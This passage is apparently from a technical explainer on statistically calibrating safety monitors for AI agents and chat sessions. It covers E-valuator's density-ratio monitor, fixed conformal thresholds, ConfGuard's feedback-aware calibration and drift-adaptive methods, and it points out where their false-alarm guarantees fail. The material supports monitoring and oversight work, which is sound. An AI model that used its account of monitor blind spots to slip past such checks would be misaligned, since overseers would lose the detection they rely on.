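If higher scores are more suspicious, a run triggers an alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold. If the developer wants false alarms in at most a share $\alpha$ of successful runs, the ideal threshold is the level $q$ that the highest score exceeds in a share $\alpha$ of those runs.

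Nobody knows $q$, but $n$ independent successful runs provide $n$ highest scores, which the developer can sort from lowest to highest. If the threshold is the $k$-th lowest of them, it falls below $q$ only when at least $k$ of the scores do. Each score has a chance of at most $1-\alpha$ of falling below $q$, so

$$P(\text{threshold} < q) \le P(\text{Bin}(n, 1-\alpha) \ge k)$$

where $\text{Bin}(n, 1-\alpha)$ is the number of successes in $n$ independent trials that each succeed with probability $1-\alpha$. The rule is to use the smallest $k$ for which the right-hand side is at most $\delta$, the risk the developer accepts of drawing a misleading calibration set.

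For example, take 100 successful runs, a false-alarm limit of 10% and a $\delta$ of 5%. On average, ten scores lie above $q$. The chance that at most four do is 2.4%, and that at most five do is 5.8%. Only the first is within $\delta$, so the developer must choose the 96th lowest score as the threshold, which leaves four runs above it. If the developer left ten runs above the threshold to match the 10% limit, the true false-alarm rate would exceed 10% for 58% of calibration sets.

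With too few runs, even the highest score is not a safe enough threshold, so the rule sets the threshold at infinity and the monitor never raises an alarm. The minimum number of runs comes from the same formula that gave 59 sessions for a 5% limit at 95% confidence.

The false-alarm rate, averaged over all calibration sets, is at most $\alpha + \delta$. In their experiments, Sadhuka and colleagues split the target rate nine to one between $\alpha$ and $\delta$. For a 5% target, $\alpha$ is 4.5% and $\delta$ is 0.5%, which requires at least 116 successful runs.

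### Density ratios and Ville's inequality

This rule limits false alarms for any score, even a useless one. To catch failing runs sooner, Sadhuka and colleagues replace the verifier's latest score with a density ratio based on all its scores so far:

$$M_t = \frac{p_{\text{fail}}(s_1, \dots, s_t)}{p_{\text{success}}(s_1, \dots, s_t)}$$

The ratio is how many times more likely this sequence of scores is in a failing run than in a successful one. Suppose a verifier scores each step "good" or "bad", and scores 60% of the steps in failing runs "bad" but only 20% in successful ones. If the steps are independent, each "bad" multiplies the ratio by $0.6/0.2 = 3$ and each "good" multiplies it by $0.4/0.8 = 0.5$, so three bad scores in a row give a ratio of 27.

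Suppose the verifier repeats its first score for the rest of the run. The second and third bad scores then add no information, so the correct ratio stays at 3. Multiplying by 3 for each bad score would give 27 in 20% of successful runs. The density ratio avoids this mistake because it compares the probabilities of whole sequences, which reflect any dependence between steps.

In successful runs, the expected next value of the ratio always equals its current value, as with a gambler's money in a fair game. In the independent example, the average multiplier is $0.2 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 1$. Statisticians call a non-negative process with this property a test martingale if it starts at 1. An e-process is a non-negative process that never exceeds some test martingale, so every test martingale is an e-process.

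By Ville's inequality, such a process has a chance of at most $\alpha$ of ever reaching $1/\alpha$. Suppose many gamblers start with $1 each, play a fair game and stop if they reach $20. They can't have more than $1 each on average, so at most one in 20 can ever reach $20. A monitor that raises an alarm at a ratio of 20 has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, no matter how long the run is or how often it checks.

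The inequality requires the exact ratio, which developers can only estimate. For each step, Sadhuka and colleagues train a simple classifier to predict success from the scores so far. They divide its predicted odds of failure by the overall odds of failure to estimate the ratio. Estimation errors break the fair-game property, so instead of relying on $1/\alpha$, E-valuator takes the highest estimated ratio in each of a separate set of successful runs and applies the sorting rule above. A poor estimate then makes the monitor worse at catching failures but leaves its false-alarm guarantee intact.

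### Comparing thresholds on six data sets

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on three sets of mathematics problems (GSM8k, MATH and AIME) and three sets of questions (HotpotQA, MedQA and MMLU-Pro). The agents were two tool-using systems, Aviary and OctoTools, and Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning step by step. The verifier was either Claude Haiku 3.5, which output a probability of success, or a model trained to grade reasoning steps. Neither verifier was very accurate, with average AUCs from 0.59 to 0.70. The main results used 20% of each data set for calibration and the rest for testing, over 50 random splits.

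With a false-alarm limit of 40%, the results on HotpotQA were:

| Method | Successful runs flagged | Failing runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Raw probability, alarm below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold from a version of Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Raw probability, threshold from the sorting rule | 12% | 36% |

E-valuator and the sorting rule on raw probabilities kept false alarms within the limit on all six data sets. Of the methods that did so, E-valuator caught the most failing runs, though it sometimes tied with others. It also usually raised alarms sooner. On MATH with a 30% limit, it took 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the others.

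Sadhuka and colleagues also tried recalibrating the verifier so that its probabilities matched how often runs succeeded, but this didn't keep false alarms within the limit either. They explain why with an invented verifier. It gives 99,000 runs a score of 0.005, and 495 of them succeed. It gives another 1,000 runs a score of 0.5, and 500 of them succeed. These scores are perfectly calibrated, but a monitor that flags every run scoring below 0.01 flags 495 of the 995 successful runs, or about half. Calibration describes how often flagged runs succeed, whereas the false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs that get flagged.

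The HotpotQA table exaggerates the benefit of density ratios, because its last two methods had different false-alarm rates. The raw probabilities produced false alarms at less than a third of the 40% rate allowed, probably because Claude Haiku tends to write round numbers, so many runs tie and the threshold can move only in large jumps. Estimated ratios combine several scores and have fewer ties. Comparing the methods at equal measured false-alarm rates would show how much of the gain comes from using the run's history.

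Safety monitors also usually need limits much lower than 30% or 40%, and lower limits require more data. In one test on MATH, Sadhuka and colleagues used only 100 labelled runs for calibration, half of them to set the threshold. The agent solved 57% of the problems, so about 28 of those 50 runs were successful. A 10% limit requires 49 successful runs, so the monitor could not have flagged anything at that limit.

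### One fixed threshold against the sequential tests

E-valuator needs a separate classifier for each step. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, a July 2026 workshop paper, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues asked whether a single fixed threshold on the verifier's score would work as well. They set the threshold in two ways, one with a guarantee that holds on average and one with a guarantee that holds with high confidence.

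The average guarantee comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*. Each calibration session has a loss between 0 and 1 that depends on the threshold. For false alarms, the loss of a safe session is 1 if the monitor flags it and 0 if not. With $n$ safe sessions and a limit of $\epsilon$, the developer chooses the most sensitive threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{(\text{total loss of the } n \text{ sessions}) + 1}{n+1} \le \epsilon$$

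The added 1 is the highest possible loss for the next session, used because its actual loss isn't known yet. The proof starts with a hypothetical threshold, the most sensitive one that would keep the average loss within $\epsilon$ if the developer could see all $n+1$ sessions. The new session is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss under this threshold would be at most $\epsilon$. The real threshold can't be more sensitive than the hypothetical one, because it is calculated using the highest possible loss for the new session. The guarantee therefore carries over as long as a less sensitive threshold never increases the loss.

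With 100 safe sessions and a 10% limit, this rule lets the monitor flag nine of them, while E-valuator's rule at 95% confidence allows four. The high-confidence version in Schirmer and colleagues' study uses a more general bound that would allow only three. The monitor therefore makes fewer detections under the stronger guarantee.

Schirmer and colleagues compared both versions with E-valuator and with a variant that uses Ville's threshold of $1/\alpha$ directly. They used solutions that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B wrote for MATH problems. Claude was right 90% of the time and Mistral 26%. For harmful interactions, they used Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, scored after each turn by the safety classifier Llama Guard, and FineHarm, a set of single-turn exchanges scored at every token.

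On MATH, the fixed threshold with a high-confidence guarantee caught about as many wrong solutions as E-valuator, and the one with a guarantee that holds on average caught somewhat more. On FineHarm, the two fixed thresholds caught more harmful outputs than any other method. E-valuator did best on the red-teaming conversations, where an attack may build up over several turns, although no method caught 80% of them. The fixed thresholds raised their correct alarms earlier on every data set, and on MATH they raised them about halfway through the solution.

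The Ville variant exceeded its false-alarm limit on Mistral's solutions at targets of 5% and 10%. Sadhuka and colleagues had seen the same problem with a related threshold and attributed it to errors in the estimated ratios. Mistral's low success rate may have made this worse, because it left few successful runs for learning how their scores behave. All the other methods stayed within their limits.

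Fixed thresholds alarming earlier seems to contradict the MATH result, where E-valuator was faster than a calibrated threshold on raw scores. The studies used different verifiers and measured delay differently. Schirmer and colleagues average the delay only over failures that the monitor catches, which can penalize a monitor for catching more. Suppose two monitors catch the same five failures 30% of the way through, and the second also catches three more at 90%. The second monitor's average delay is 52.5%, compared with 30% for the first, although it was just as fast on the failures both caught. This effect can't explain the FineHarm result, where the fixed thresholds caught more failures and also alarmed earlier. Plotting the share of all failures caught up to each step would allow a fairer comparison.

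Schirmer and colleagues used the same method to limit missed detections, by calibrating on unsafe sessions instead of safe ones. When the limit on misses was strict, the false-alarm rate was high. One threshold can guarantee a limit on either rate, but it can guarantee both limits only if the scores separate safe sessions from unsafe ones well enough.

### A monitor whose decisions affect its later scores

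E-valuator and the fixed thresholds stop at the first alarm. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) studies a monitor that keeps running after an alarm and whose past decisions affect its later scores. The monitor checks the data used by an agent that schedules machine maintenance. A neural network uses the last 30 cycles of sensor readings to estimate how many operating cycles an engine has left. Each new window starts one cycle later, so neighbouring windows share 29 of their 30 cycles.

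An engine's remaining life can't rise, and it falls by at most one cycle for each cycle the engine runs. The monitor takes the last $k$ estimates it accepted, subtracts from each the number of cycles that have passed since then, and finds the median. It escalates the window to a human planner if the new estimate is too far from that median or too close to zero.

A rejected estimate can therefore lead to more rejections. In an invented example with $k = 5$, the monitor has accepted estimates of 84, 83, 82, 81 and 80 cycles, and it allows a difference of up to 10. The next estimates are 65, 64, 63 and so on, because the network has detected real wear. Based on the history, the monitor expects 79, 78 and 77, so each estimate is 14 cycles below the expected value. The monitor rejects all of them, so its history never changes and the difference stays at 14.

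Calibrating on separate windows misses this effect if it computes the scores as though the monitor had accepted every window. In the example, the history would contain three new estimates after three windows, so the median would move and the difference would disappear. The calibration data would contain only three high scores, whereas the running monitor raises an alarm at every window.

Arunkumar and colleagues measured the error on FD001, a NASA data set of simulated turbofan engines. They used ten engines to set thresholds meant to escalate 5% of clean windows, then ran the monitor on 100 others. With $k = 5$, it escalated 14.0% of their 10,196 clean windows. For the engine at the 90th percentile, it escalated a third of the windows.

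### Calibrating the monitor as it runs

The repair is to run the monitor from start to finish on each clean calibration engine, with its decisions feeding back into its history as they would in use. Arunkumar and colleagues multiply the original thresholds by a factor $\lambda$ of at least 1 and record the share of each engine's windows that the monitor escalates. They then apply conformal risk control with this share as the loss. For $m$ engines and a target of $\rho$, they choose the smallest $\lambda$ for which

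$$\frac{1}{m+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m}\tilde L_i(\lambda) + 1\right) \le \rho$$

A wider threshold can sometimes cause more escalations, because accepting one more window changes all the later medians. Angelopoulos and colleagues showed that conformal risk control can then fail badly. The tilde marks their remedy, which defines $\tilde L_i(\lambda)$ as the highest share of engine $i$'s windows escalated at $\lambda$ or any larger value, so it cannot increase as $\lambda$ increases.

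Even if the monitor escalates nothing on the calibration engines, the left-hand side is still $1/(m+1)$. A 5% target therefore requires at least 19 engines, and a 1% target requires at least 99. With fewer engines, the rule sets the threshold to infinity and the monitor never escalates.

Arunkumar and colleagues tested this on the 100 FD001 engines by splitting them into halves and using each half to set the threshold for the other. They did the same with 248 engines from FD004, which has more varied operating conditions. The table also includes a monitor with a fixed range and no history.

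| Data and monitor | Clean windows escalated, per-window calibration | Clean windows escalated, whole-engine calibration | 90th-percentile engine, whole-engine calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| FD001, fixed range | 5.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| FD001, $k = 5$ | 14.0% | 3.4% | 8.4% |
| FD001, $k = 10$ | 7.7% | 3.0% | 9.2% |
| FD001, $k = 30$ | 2.7% | 2.7% | 7.6% |
| FD004, $k = 10$ | 6.6% | 4.5% | 13.7% |
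| FD004, $k = 30$ | 3.0% | 3.0% | 6.1% |

The 14.0% applies only to the shortest history. With $k = 30$, the setting Arunkumar and colleagues use in the rest of the paper, the original thresholds already met the target and the repair left them unchanged. This may be partly because a median of 30 estimates takes about 15 windows to move, even if the monitor accepts everything. The per-window calibration would then already include long runs of high scores and produce a wider threshold.

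The fixed range does not use history, so feedback can't explain why it exceeded 5%. The small number of calibration engines, only ten, and differences between their records and the test engines' may have contributed. Widening the threshold by 2% then reduced its escalations almost to zero, presumably because many scores were just above the old threshold.

A third data set, MetroPT-3, shows that many windows can't make up for too few trajectories. It contains readings taken every ten minutes from a compressor unit in the Porto metro, but its test data covers only two failures. Two trajectories can't support a 5% guarantee, so Arunkumar and colleagues kept the per-window thresholds, which escalated 7.5% of clean windows.

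### What an average can hide

E-valuator's guarantee limits the chance that a successful run has any alarm, whereas ConfGuard's limits the expected share of an engine's windows that the monitor escalates. The FD001 test engines have about 100 windows each, so the monitor could escalate five windows on every engine and still meet the 5% target. A chat monitor that ends the session at its first alarm needs a guarantee like E-valuator's.

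ConfGuard's guarantee is also an average over calibration sets, so a small set can easily give a threshold that is too low. If a developer targets a 5% false-alarm rate and sets the threshold at the highest score in any of 19 calibration sessions, the true rate exceeds 10% for 14% of calibration sets. With 199 sessions and the same target, the true rate exceeds 10% for fewer than 1% of sets.

Averaging over sessions can hide differences between kinds of traffic, such as those Alfano and colleagues found. If 90% of benign sessions have a false-alarm rate of 1%, the other 10% can have a rate of 41% without violating a 5% guarantee. A developer can calibrate each group separately, but then every group needs its own 19 or 59 sessions, and the developer needs a way to identify each new session's group.

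In ConfGuard, Arunkumar and colleagues found that the $k = 30$ monitor escalated 8% of windows drawn from after engine wear had begun, compared with 2.7% of all windows. A guarantee for whole trajectories doesn't apply separately to their late stages, when a false alarm may be most disruptive.

No version of the guarantee limits the rate for the worst session, so a single engine could still have every window escalated. Limiting the expected share of windows escalated does make extreme cases rare. If that share is at most 5%, no more than 10% of clean engines can have half or more of their windows escalated, on average over calibration sets.

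All the guarantees assume that the calibration sessions resemble those in use. Arunkumar and colleagues tested this assumption on simulated engines with several patterns of prediction error. When calibration and test engines had the same pattern, the $k = 30$ monitor escalated 2.1% to 3.4% of clean windows on average, and at most 5.5% in any repetition. When they calibrated on smoothly varying errors and tested on engines that switched between operating conditions, it escalated 4.0% on average and at most 6.1%. The rate stayed low under this mismatch, but the theory does not guarantee a limit for it.

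Replaying recorded engine sensor data through a monitor works because an escalation doesn't alter the recorded readings. But if a chat monitor asks for confirmation or switches to a stricter model, the user may write something different next, so a replay can't show what would have happened after the first alarm. A replay can still measure the share of sessions with any alarm, because the monitor wouldn't have changed anything before the first one.

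### Giving recent sessions more weight

If sessions change gradually, recent ones are a better guide than old ones. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give each calibration example a weight between 0 and 1 and calculate how far the error rate can exceed its target. For a monitor with a false-alarm target of $\alpha$, the result is

$$\text{false-alarm rate} \le \alpha + \frac{\sum_i w_i d_i}{1 + \sum_i w_i}$$

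Here $w_i$ is the weight of calibration session $i$. The distance $d_i$ measures how much swapping session $i$ with the new session changes the joint distribution of all the sessions. It is 0 if the swap changes nothing and 1 if someone could always detect the swap. For independent sessions, $d_i$ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of the two sessions. If all the sessions are exchangeable, every $d_i$ is zero and the weights do not weaken the guarantee.

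Suppose a developer has 1,000 independent benign sessions and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, and each step back in time moves a session's distribution 0.0001 further from the new session's. With equal weights, the average distance is about 0.05, and the formula gives an upper bound of 15% on the false-alarm rate. If each session's weight is 1% smaller than that of the next more recent one, the bound is 7%.

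The fading weights reduce the effective sample size. They add up to 99, so the new session counts as one in 100 instead of one in 1,001 in setting the threshold. If the weights faded by 10% per session, the new session would count as one in ten, and no finite threshold could guarantee 5%.

Barber and colleagues tried fading weights on the Australian Electricity data. Ordinary prediction intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time fell far short of that for a long stretch, while the weighted intervals stayed near 90%. But the developer must choose the weights before seeing the data, and the distances are usually unknown, so the formula is more useful for deciding how to weight sessions than for certifying a false-alarm rate.

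*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues, 2023) extends the weights to losses such as the share of windows escalated. Arunkumar and colleagues write that ConfGuard would need a weighted argument of this kind to cover drift and that they haven't derived one. The extension would probably apply to ConfGuard with little change, because it requires a loss that never rises as the threshold widens, and ConfGuard's adjusted loss already meets that condition.

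### Adjusting the threshold after each session

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about how the data change. Their method adjusts the target itself after each observation. For a monitor, let $\text{err}_t$ be 1 if benign session $t$ raises a false alarm and 0 if it doesn't. The working target then changes by

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

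where $\gamma$ is the step size. With a 5% target and a step size of 0.005, a false alarm lowers the working target by 0.00475, which raises the threshold. Each benign session without an alarm raises the working target by 0.00025, so 19 of them cancel out one false alarm.

The working target can't drift far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the threshold is infinite, so no false alarm can occur and the working target must rise again. Above 1, every session raises an alarm and the working target must fall. Adding up all the steps then shows that after $T$ sessions the measured false-alarm rate differs from $\alpha$ by at most

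$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{T\gamma}$$

With these settings and a starting value of 5%, the limit is 19 percentage points after 1,000 sessions and 1.9 after 10,000. It holds even if sessions are dependent and their distribution keeps changing.

This is a guarantee about the long-run average, so a week of constant false alarms followed by months without any could satisfy it. A larger step size makes the threshold adapt faster to change but also swing more widely. Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 to predict the volatility of 12 stocks, with intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. The adaptive intervals contained it close to 90% of the time for all 12, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when fixed intervals failed.

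A stock's volatility is known the next day, but an operator doesn't know whether a session was benign unless someone reviews it. If harmful sessions are very rare, the operator could treat all unflagged sessions as benign and review only the flagged ones. At a 5% false-alarm rate and a million sessions a day, that would still require 50,000 reviews a day. Controlling the share of attacks missed would be harder, because the operator would also have to find attacks among the unflagged sessions.

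Adapting to false alarms also makes the monitor miss more harmful requests while the threshold is high, just as raising the threshold by hand during the week of the chemistry course would.
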